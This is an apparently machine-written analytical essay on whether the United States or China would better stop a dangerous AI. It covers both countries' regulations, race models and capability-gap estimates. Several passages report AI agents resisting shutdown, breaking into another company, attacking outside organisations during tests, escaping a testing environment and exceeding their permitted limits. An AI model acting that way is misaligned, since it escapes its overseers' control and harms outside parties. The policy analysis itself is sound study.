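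The author doubts whether such monitors would speak up. In the Soviet Union, officials hid known flaws in a type of nuclear reactor from the people who operated it, and one exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. A Chinese official who found a problem in a prestigious AI project might likewise ignore it or accept a superficial repair to avoid a reputation as a troublemaker. The author worries that this expectation is jingoistic, but notes that the Chinese state has often punished people for pointing out real problems. An engineer with a warning would have to take it privately to the Party, where officials might not want to hear it.

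The beginning of the COVID-19 pandemic gives reason both to hope that China's government would stop a dangerous AI system and to doubt that it would act in time. Police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new disease, and a few weeks later the government sealed off a city of eleven million people. The state was slow to admit the danger and then acted with a force that few democracies could have matched. Late action still saved lives in the pandemic, but a delay of several weeks might be too long if an AI were improving quickly or copying itself.

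Elections could in principle make American officials act sooner. The LessWrong author cites polls in which Americans are sceptical of AI, but observes that this scepticism has not produced effective legislation. The author fears that politicians will feel able to intervene only after a dangerous model has escaped. Chinese officials face less public pressure of this kind. In *Глас от Пекин*, Au (2026), a British writer living in Beijing, cites a survey in which 93% of Chinese respondents expected AI to improve their daily lives, the highest share in any country.

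### Why a Chinese lead might still be worse

OscarD reaches the opposite conclusion by looking at developers rather than officials. Most research on misalignment has come from the West, and his impression is that far fewer people in China understand the danger deeply. He therefore expects less effort to prevent AI takeover if China leads, though he attributes part of the gap to the West's general lead in AI research.

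He also argues that, because the United States is ahead now, China could probably gain only a narrow lead, and both countries would then race recklessly. An American lead could be large enough to let the United States slow down at the crucial moment, though he is unsure that it would. However, a Chinese government that had overtaken America would probably have centralised control of its developers, which might reduce competition between them and leave more time for safety. He thinks this effect is fairly weak and that centralisation brings its own problems. The narrow-lead argument is an objection to any close race, whoever is ahead, and does little to show which government would intervene in one.

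Participants in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* made a stronger case that a dangerous system would be more likely to go unnoticed in China. One thought the world would be less likely to learn of warning signs or reckless decisions from a Chinese project, because the state controls the media and the CCP suppressed information about the origins of COVID. The same participant listed American checks that China mostly lacks, including voters, courts, a free press and independent non-profits. Another would not count on a "Chinese Yudkowsky", a public critic like Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American writer who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone.

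This last claim may be too pessimistic. An EA Forum commenter who had taught at a Chinese university said that the list of forbidden subjects there was short and expected people to be free to discuss extinction risks from AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, whose concerns gained credibility when prominent Chinese figures joined international meetings and statements. However, discussing the risk in general is much safer than accusing a particular company or official of hiding a dangerous model.

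The answer depends largely on what developers must give up for safety. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the same LessWrong thread that spending 5% more than a company's short-term commercial interest justifies might leave roughly a 50% chance of AI takeover. If so small an effort makes that much difference, it matters which developers would make it, and even the pro-China post's author thinks American developers take more care. If safety requires closing a profitable project for years, a state that can overrule its companies has the advantage, provided it recognises the need.

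There is one report of a senior Chinese politician who recognises the danger of AI takeover. Joseph Chu, the commenter who discussed communism with OscarD, recalled an interview that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, gave to the television host Jon Stewart. By Chu's account, Hinton had met a member of the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee of about two dozen people, and found this person very serious about the danger. Hinton came away thinking China more likely than the United States to do something about it. This is hearsay, and the politician had an obvious reason to sound responsible in front of a famous visitor, so it is at most evidence that someone near the top is aware of the danger.

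### What China's rules require

The Chinese government has already held up AI products on a large scale. In 2023 companies delayed their chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, finished its rules on generative AI, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. The rules mostly protect the regime. Sacks says they forbid incitement against the state and require every product offered to the public to follow core socialist values. Companies must register their algorithms for review before launch, and the review is mainly meant to check that the models comply with censorship.

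The measures since then differ a great deal in purpose and in legal force.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules (2023) | Binding | Political content |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, revised 2025 and 2026) | Guidance | Many risks, including loss of control |
| Policy on AI agents (May 2026) | Instructions from three government agencies | Agents that act improperly |
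| Rules on companion chatbots (2026) | Binding | Self-harm and suicide |
| Export list for AI technologies (October 2026) | Registration binding, licensing in draft | Misuse and transfer abroad |
| Agent safety standard | In drafting, to be mandatory | Safety of agents |

The frameworks discuss catastrophe the most. CNA reports that the first, from September 2024, did not rule out a future AI that would obtain resources by itself, replicate, seek power and compete with humans for control. A year later, the second added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said this principle concerned threats to human survival. Prominent organizations helped write the second framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found leading laboratories, universities and government-linked technical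 bodies in its acknowledgments, as well as Alibaba and Huawei.

In September 2026 China's main standards body for AI safety issued the third version of its framework. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) discussed it shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Sacks says the new framework responds to recent incidents, including some in which AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, resisted attempts to shut them down. A report linked to the CAC followed, and she thinks a reader could mistake it for an American or European safety memo. It covers catastrophic loss of control of superintelligent AI and recommends testing systems before deployment and monitoring them afterwards.

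These texts contradict the claim that Chinese officials care only about censorship, but they do not require developers to stop a dangerous system. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first framework as a toolbox and "not a new hard law". According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, a revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI but created no new binding duties for AI developers. Seventeen Chinese companies have made safety commitments through an industry alliance, but China Daily describes these as voluntary.

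The May 2026 policy is more practical. It names "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents and tells developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour. The agent safety standard would go further. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told CNA that it would be the world's first mandatory one. In an earlier report, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, Concordia AI expected a basic security framework to come first among six standards planned for the following one or two years. Until the mandatory standard exists, China's strictest rules cover other matters, such as companion chatbots. Sacks met companies so worried about the chatbot rules that some had removed their products from app stores.

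Outsiders also find it hard to learn what Chinese testers discover. In July 2025 CAICT, a government research institute, published safety evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated nine of them medium risk. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that the institute has anonymised most of its results. Customers and foreign governments cannot tell from an anonymous score which model needs attention.

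The new export rules show how quickly companies can respond to the state. On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry began requiring registration before anyone transfers listed AI technologies abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The ministry also asked for comments on a draft licensing system, which covers certain very large models and those that rank in the world's top ten. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson who said one reason for the rules was to keep AI under human control. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that by November Tencent and Moonshot had released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities and Alibaba had withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model.

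The companies may have had other motives. American developers were restricting their most cyber-capable models too, and Tencent's chief AI scientist said that models would soon be able to do real harm. Even if the draft did drive their decision, it concerns what foreigners may obtain, so it would not make a company interrupt a training run in China.

That gap may soon narrow. On 3 November an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the agency was speeding up legislation on developing and using AI models. SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* reports that he wants developers to disclose risks, accidents and vulnerabilities. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn* adds that the agency plans transition periods and looser rules for experiments to avoid overburdening companies.

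### What American law leaves to the companies

American rules target catastrophe more directly, but they give the government little power to prevent one. The LessWrong author wrote that no bill that would meaningfully help AI safety had passed. This is true of Congress, but California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, including a model evading its developer's control. They must also report serious incidents to the state, usually within fifteen days, and may not punish employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties but requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, applies from January 2027. Neither law requires developers to get a licence before training or releasing a model.

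Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. They agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor who found a dangerous model would depend on the company to act. A president who wanted to close a data centre could probably find emergency powers to do so.

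So far the companies themselves have decided when to stop. After OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, it paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also attacked outside organisations during tests, stopped external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a much broader pause, covering training, testing and the use of tools by its most capable models, until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests.

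These decisions contradict the claim that American developers never slow down. OpenAI gave up time on its most valuable models without a government order, and it published an account of the first incident. By contrast, CNA reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got out of a British testing environment and that Moonshot had not answered Reuters' questions. This gives some support to people who expect to hear more about American failures than Chinese ones.

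A company can also be slow to discover what its own systems have done. Hugging Face made the July attack public four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI itself then decided how long to pause. Commercial pressure can change such decisions, as it did in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

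Most of the American incidents happened during training or testing, before the models were publicly released, so China's pre-launch review of chatbots would have come too late to prevent them. The May policy on agents is closer to what would be needed, if regulators can see what happens inside a developer's systems.

### Neither government wants to slow down

Trump and Xi agreed at their September summit to hold talks on AI, but neither committed to slowing its development. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. He said afterwards that he still intended to outpace China. Xi said that AI must remain under human control, which commits him to very little about the speed of development.

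Chinese officials suspect that the calls for a slowdown are meant to hold China back. The foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering", and China Daily, as quoted by CNA, called the American executives' appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. The suspicion is understandable because the companies asking for restraint are ahead. But the Chinese government is also pushing for AI in every industry, and Lin (2026) reports in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* that people in China treat the fear of losing control as an American problem.

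A simpler reason for the calm may be that Chinese AI is behind. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that worry American developers, and said that Chinese companies might need to speed up. An EA Forum commenter who had spent almost a decade in China raised a related objection to the government's safety statements, arguing that a country that is behind gives up nothing by promising restraint and that Beijing would talk differently if it were close to AGI. China's conduct so far cannot show whether it would hold back if it were ahead, because it has not had to give up a lead to be careful.

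The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and detaining those responsible. If leaders believe this would work, they may move faster on AI because they have less reason to slow down in advance.

An opinion article in the New York Times predicted in November that China would eventually panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies. *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, dismissed this as fiction. *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that some Chinese scholars worry more about the United States, where they fear Trump's permissive approach is becoming a minority position in Washington. If American politicians slow their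 own developers, they will probably also try to slow Chinese ones by cutting off advanced chips and the tools to make them, because their opponents would otherwise accuse them of handing China a victory.

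## Calculated models: when racing comes out better than not racing

Many people in this debate believe that China would use dominant AI worse than the United States would, which is a reason to race. They also believe that a race makes it more likely that everyone loses control of AI, which is a reason not to. In a July 2024 post, niplav tried to calculate which reason outweighs the other. The post is a dialogue in which Abdullah wants to pause AI development and Benjamin objects that a pause would hand the technology to China. niplav expected the calculation to favour not racing and was surprised when it favoured racing.

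### The July 2024 estimate

niplav gives the United States two choices. It can race China to transformative AI, which means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or it can stand aside while China builds it alone. A third possibility, which he adds later, is an international project with no rival and no time pressure. For each scenario he estimates the risk of extinction and the value of the future if humanity survives, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the future under an international project is 1.

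| Scenario | Extinction risk | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wins a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| China wins a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.640 |
| China proceeds alone | 15% | 0.85 | 0.7225 |
| International project | 2% | 1.00 | 0.980 |

The last column is the chance of survival multiplied by the value of the future. These figures are averages, but the post uses a range for each input. In its Monte Carlo estimate, a computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this 100,000 times. The mean of the results is the expected value, and their spread shows how much the outcome could vary. niplav gives Chinese-led futures a wider range than American-led ones, so a few of them come out worse than extinction.

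Because the program draws the risk and the value independently, the mean result is the product of their averages. For China alone, that product is 0.7225, and the simulation gave 0.722. For a race, the program also draws a year in which each country would succeed, and the country with the earlier year wins. The median year is about 2037 for the United States and about a year later for China. The mean value of racing was 0.754.

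Racing therefore has the better mean outcome, by about 0.03. Outcomes within each option vary by more than ten times that amount, and neither option is better across the whole range. Running the program longer would estimate the two means more precisely, but it would not improve the guesses they depend on.

niplav explains most of those guesses. He puts the risk higher for China because misalignment seems to get less attention there. He stops at 20% because he thinks success depends more on how hard the problem turns out to be than on how much effort people make, and because a worried Xi Jinping could get the whole Chinese state to act. He values a Chinese-led future at 0.80 partly because he expects nearly every government to handle the distant future badly, and partly because he sees a 35% chance that whoever controls American AI would ignore the public and seize power. He also writes that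 the People's Republic has not started any wars, which overlooks its invasion of Vietnam in 1979.

### Changing the inputs

The calculations from here to the end of the next table use niplav's inputs but do not appear in his post.

If the US wins a share *p* of races, the value of racing is 0.855 × *p* + 0.640 × (1 − *p*). For this to equal 0.754, *p* must be about 0.53, so a country with a year's head start wins only slightly more than half the time.

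This is because the program picks the two countries' dates independently. In one simulated race the technology may be easy enough for China to build in 2033 but too hard for the United States until 2060, although both are trying to solve much the same problem. niplav admits that this puts the countries further apart than a real lead would, but thought it might affect the outcome only slightly. A commenter suggested making China's date one year after America's, give or take a year. niplav later replied that he had linked the dates and that the values had not changed perceptibly. This is puzzling, because with the commenter's figures the United States would win about 84% of races and racing would be worth 0.82, rising to about 0.83 at a 90% win rate. Unless the revised version left much more to chance than the commenter suggested, the original understates the case for racing, by an amount that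 depends on how far ahead the United States really is.

The other inputs matter just as much. If nothing else changes, not racing comes out better once the extinction risk under a US lead exceeds roughly 16%. With a 90% win rate, the threshold is about 23%.

niplav's own estimate of the risk is far above both thresholds. A footnote puts it at about 55%, and he later gave about 60%, mostly from races, and 45% if there were no race. He had used lower figures in the post to take the point of view of a typical reader. With 60% for any race and 45% for China alone, racing is worth 0.35 and not racing 0.47. The author's own beliefs therefore give the opposite answer to the one in his title, even if the United States wins 90% of races.

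| Change to the inputs | Racing | Not racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.72 | Racing |
| US wins 90% of races | 0.83 | 0.72 | Racing |
| Risk is 20% whoever wins the race | 0.70 | 0.72 | Not racing |
| Risk is 10% if China proceeds alone | 0.75 | 0.77 | Not racing |
| Every Chinese-led future is worth 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.43 | Racing |
| Risk is 60% in a race and 45% without one | 0.35 | 0.47 | Not racing |

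The fifth row shows how much the arguments about rulers matter. Someone who considers a Chinese-led future only half as good as one under an international project should race even at a fairly high risk of extinction. OscarD could put almost any figure in that row, depending on how much worse he thinks a CCP-led future would be than the best ones.

The fourth row is based on a commenter's objection that racing harms safety so much that China alone would be less dangerous than an American victory in a race. The post has the opposite order, with a 15% risk from China alone and a 10% risk from an American victory. Lowering the risk from China alone to about 11% would be enough to change the original answer, but at a 90% win rate it would have to fall to about 2%.

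### If negotiations fail

niplav also asks how likely an international project would have to be for the United States to seek one instead of racing. He tried two figures. A 10% chance gave 0.748, slightly worse than racing, and a 20% chance gave 0.774, which was better. His summary therefore says that advocating a project is worthwhile at 20% or more, but the means in the first table put the break-even point near 12%. Benjamin ends the dialogue by calling 10% reasonable and 20% too high to believe, so a threshold between the two makes a difference. If the US won 90% of races, however, the project would need about a 43% chance.

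These thresholds depend on the assumption that if negotiations fail, the United States stands aside and China goes ahead alone. A supporter of an international project disputed this in the comments. The commenter wanted a treaty but was not asking the United States to stop while China continued, partly because a rival that faces no competition has less reason to cooperate. The commenter added that many people feel obliged to hold back alone if a collective agreement fails. Another reader suspected that many supporters of a pause would want the United States to lift it if China refused to cooperate.

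If a failed attempt at the project leads to a race, seeking the project first is better than racing immediately at any chance of success above zero. Even a 10% chance would be worth 0.777, more than the post's version with a 20% chance. This assumes the United States can negotiate without losing much of its lead, but the choice between diplomacy and racing is much less stark than it appears in the post.

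### China's response

Several readers thought the largest omission was China's response. In the program, if the United States stands aside, China carries on and succeeds four years later than it would have in a race. One reader, who had built a similar model, expected China to slow down too if America did. Not racing came out better in that model unless the reader badly distorted the inputs, though the reader admitted that the model might contain unfair assumptions of its own.

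Another reader described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a problem from game theory in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither competed than if both did. Competing will therefore always come out as the best choice for one side if the calculation holds the other's behaviour fixed. The author agreed that this mattered and regretted that he did not know how to quantify it.

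The readers then argued about whether repeated dealings would solve the problem. If both sides know which round is the last, each expects the other to compete in it. Neither then has a reason to hold back in the round before, and by the same reasoning cooperation fails from the start. Cooperation can survive if another round is always likely enough. One participant replied that real governments do not reason backwards from a known final round, and that a government may do best to cooperate if it expects its rival to copy its last move. This seems right for export controls or testing agreements, where either side can respond within months. It is much less reassuring if one side could win permanently in a single move.

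Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies the prisoner's dilemma as central to the case for racing and rejects that model. It argues that racing raises risks for the racing country too and makes the rival more likely to race. If these effects are large enough, racing is no longer the best response to everything the rival might do.

### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known mathematical model of such a race is much older. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, treats safety as something a team can give up for speed. The teams could be companies or countries.

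Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster, which affects everyone.

A team scores 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team scores 1 minus its *enmity*, which measures how much it minds a rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

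Suppose there are two teams and both know each other's capabilities. Call the leader's advantage in capability *d*, its safety *s* and the enmity *e*. The follower has two options:

- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the follower then gets 1 − *e*, so this option is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can cut its own safety until it overtakes. To make up for the leader's advantage, its safety has to be just below *s* − *d*. It then wins, so this option is worth almost *s* − *d*.

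The follower has no reason to overtake as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without being overtaken, so it chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or complete safety if the lead is larger than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and reason, that the follower's gain from winning would not make up for the extra risk.

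If the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so the risk of disaster is 40%. The follower's expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it lets the leader win and almost 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 if it overtakes, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the enmity is 1 and the lead is the same, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%. This 30-point increase comes entirely from how much each team minds losing, since their capabilities are unchanged.

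The formula gives the safest outcome the leader can expect. If the two teams choose at the same time, lower levels of safety can also be stable whenever enmity is below 1. If the follower has already cut its safety, the leader has to do the same, and then neither team gains by changing alone.

A larger lead reduces the danger in this model, and supporters of export controls make a similar argument. More competitors increase the danger. If enmity is 1, teams' capabilities vary as widely as their safety can, and everyone knows everyone's capability, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. With two teams, the risk falls to 50% if neither knows any team's capability, including its own. Knowing capabilities raises the risk because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues call this result surprising and point out that secrecy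 could also make it harder to build the trust that reduces enmity.

In the 2024 estimate, a future in which humanity survives is worth 0.80 if China wins the race and 0.95 if America wins. A Chinese win is therefore worth about 16% less, which implies an enmity, *e*, of about 0.16. Any lead larger than 0.16 would then allow complete safety. Two governments that believed these figures would have little reason to race recklessly. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

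In a 2013 LessWrong discussion of the report, one commenter complained that it modelled the savings from skimping on safety but left out the damage to a company's reputation. Carmakers fit air bags, despite the cost, because customers want them. Others replied that a ruthless organisation can protect its reputation by hiding its failures. The criticism has some force for companies that sell AI to cautious customers, but much less for a secret military project.

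### Models that let the disaster be worse than defeat

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that losing to a rival can be as bad as a disaster, but no worse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a disaster to be worse than even the most hated defeat, since most governments would rather see a rival become dominant than have everyone die. In its model, two states choose either to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, or to pause for maximum safety. The result depends on the size of the lead, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad losing control would be.

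For two equally capable states, a winner-take-all prize and fairly low uncertainty, their formulas give two thresholds. If a safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat 0, a mutual pause becomes stable once the harm from losing control reaches about 1.6. A state would pause while its rival raced only if the harm were above about 8.9. Between these two figures, each state will pause only if it trusts the other to pause. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a race is less attractive when neither side can be confident of winning.

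Roussel and colleagues also find cases in which the leading state pauses and the weaker one races because it sees a chance to catch up. This is close to what many Americans fear from China. But a state that "pauses" in their model can still win, so the model describes slow, careful development better than a real moratorium. They expect pausing to become more attractive as concern grows, and cite polls and government summits from 2023 and 2024 as evidence. However, the September 2026 summit showed that leaders can endorse human control of AI while refusing to slow down.

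*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that fear of disaster gives a country no reason to accept second place if the disaster would hurt it just as badly whether it finishes first or second. The crucial difference between the models is whether holding back makes a disaster less likely. In the model by Roussel and colleagues it does, because a state that pauses and still wins does so safely. A government that expects its rival to build the same dangerous system a few months later will not believe that holding back reduces the risk.

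*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. As long as the more advanced company is ahead of that knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would put them out of business. They race when this risk is low, but constant racing is no longer stable when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint can be stable, so the outcome depends largely on what each company expects the other to do.

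Suppose racing raised both companies' profits by 10% a year and safety knowledge advanced at half the speed of a race. The companies would give up about five percentage points of growth by keeping to the safe speed. If the annual risk of disaster from racing were constant and above about 5%, both would be better off holding back together. They might race anyway, because at moderate risk neither can safely stop alone.

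In this model, secrecy makes the danger worse. A company that can hide its progress for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by breaking an unspoken agreement. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, each team chooses its level of safety only once and cannot respond to what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, a government should want to know more about its rival's AI when the two are trying to keep holding back, but may be safer knowing less when they are already committed to a single sprint.

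### Whether first place is worth what the models assume

All these calculations put a value on finishing first. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a LessWrong post from early 2025, questions whether the prize is real. Its author, Mateusz, who wrote it for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, separates four premises that people who favour racing usually run together:

1. AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
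2. It would be good for the United States to be the first to have it.
3. The United States can get it soon enough to justify the effort.
4. Trying to get it is still America's best option after allowing for how other countries would respond.

The 2024 estimate includes a version of the second premise in the values it assigns to American and Chinese futures. It largely assumes the third, since in its model whoever finishes first determines the future, and it leaves out most of the fourth.

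Mateusz concentrates on the third premise. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to get the political results it wanted. The people of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal have violently turned away outsiders with only Stone Age technology. Dominating China without causing morally unacceptable harm might therefore need an even larger technological gap than the one between the islanders and an industrial country. Recursive self-improvement could in theory produce such a gap, but nobody knows when it would start or where it would stop.

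The island is a poor comparison, as the post partly acknowledges, because no industrial country would gain much by subduing it. The wars are better evidence, but they show how hard it is to govern a hostile population more than how hard it is to disable a rival's weapons. An AI that could reliably find and destroy nuclear forces would change the balance of power even if it could not make anyone accept American values.

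If the third premise is false, the race may end without a winner. Both countries could build up AI-assisted forces that deter each other from attacking, as American and Soviet forces did in the Cold War. The danger would be greater if either country put AI in control of nuclear weapons. The post also argues that an AI might be able to destroy or destabilise civilisation but not reliably give its owner victory. The country that finished first would then take the risks in niplav's calculation without getting most of the benefit.

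The United States might instead gain a real but temporary advantage, and Mateusz asks what it would do before China caught up. It did not attack Moscow in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s, although it could see that each was building up a nuclear force. A cyberattack on China's AI programme would probably be hard too. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, took years to prepare, and China has far more technical staff than Iran and would be expecting an attack. The post argues that if Washington would not use its advantage, there is no point in racing for it.

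This goes too far, because a temporary lead might still help in negotiations or deter an attack. The post also concludes that anyone who finds it plausible that a decisive advantage is out of reach should probably reject the case for racing. That does not follow either, because a small chance of a very large benefit can justify a risky policy, and a small chance of a Chinese victory can justify trying to prevent one. How small the chance can be depends on the extinction risk and the value of each future, the two inputs people disagree about most.

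One of niplav's readers thought that so many arbitrary numbers showed a numerical approach was futile, and that people might as well just rank the possible futures. niplav answered that people can't decide what to do from a ranking without knowing the probability of each future. That is right, and the numbers also make it easier to see where two people disagree. If one puts the extinction risk under an American lead at 10% and the other at 30%, they can agree about everything else in the calculation, including the character of the Chinese government, and still choose opposite policies. They would need evidence about the AI systems and the people building them to decide who is right, because more simulations would only reflect what each already believes.

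## Capability tests: how far behind Chinese models are

Several of these calculations depend on the size of the American lead. Government testers, research groups and hobbyists have measured it repeatedly, and all of them put American models ahead, with estimates for 2026 ranging from about three months to about ten. The estimates differ partly because the tests measure different skills, and partly because test scores have to be converted into months.

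### From scores to months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring models. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 LessWrong post whose authors also run a coding benchmark called WeirdML, divides most benchmarks into steps of five percentage points. For each step, it measures the time between when a closed model, whose weights its developer keeps private, first reaches it and when an open-weight model does. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several steps on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

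A lag of this kind describes a gap that has already closed, and nobody can know yet how long an open-weight model will take to match today's best closed model. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gave GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), a lag of only 3.4 months, because it equalled a version of GPT released that much earlier. Both scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. The best closed model at the time had already reached 60.

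The lag also depends on which Western model's release it is measured from. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scores Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, at 151.6 on its own combined index. That is just above GPT-5 (150.0), released in August 2025, and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released that November. Kimi was therefore more than eight months behind if the lag is measured from the release of GPT-5, which it matched, but five months behind if it is measured from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, which it did not match.

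Epoch's method is closer to the second. For each day from January to late May 2026, it found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than the best open-weight one. It counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulations that resampled the benchmark scores. The average lag was four months under this generous rule, and six months when the open-weight model had to have the higher score.

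### The estimates for 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the US Commerce Department, made the most detailed estimate. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek had conceded a gap of three to six months in its technical paper, as quoted in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), a collection of comments from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested only the ability to carry out cyberattacks. It also tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, jointly with CAISI in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

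Some widely quoted figures measure the gap in scores rather than in time. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI put the gap at 2.7% on a leaderboard, and ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) cites the institute among those who think China is erasing the American lead. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% in October, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. Newer estimates of the lag in months appear in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from September and October, and in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November.

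| Date (2026) | Source | Models | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | DeepSeek, quoted by CFR | DeepSeek V4 | Its own assessment | 3 to 6 months |
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | Nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| May | Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models | Combined index | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| Undated | *How far behind are open models* | Best open-weight and closed models | 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
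| June | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 and closed models | Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| July | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and closed models | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| July | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 and the best US cyber models | 32-step simulated attack | Step 17 against 28.5, on average |
| Undated | Stanford | Leading US and Chinese models | Leaderboard score | 2.7% |
| September | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
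| October | Bloomberg, in The Straits Times | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's best | LiveBench score | 3% |
| October | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| November | Tom's Hardware | Chinese and Western models | Projection | Up to 9 months |

Gaps measured in percentages make China look much closer than gaps measured in months, but the percentages depend heavily on how hard the test is. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 6% below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on graduate-level science questions (90 against 96) and 42% below it on abstract puzzles (46 against 79). Bloomberg's 3% is the difference between 81.1 and 83.4 on LiveBench, where only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese. Bloomberg's analyst, Robert Lea, cautioned that such rankings shift. Kimi K3 fell from third on the Intelligence Index in July to ninth by mid-September, after four American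 companies had released new models.

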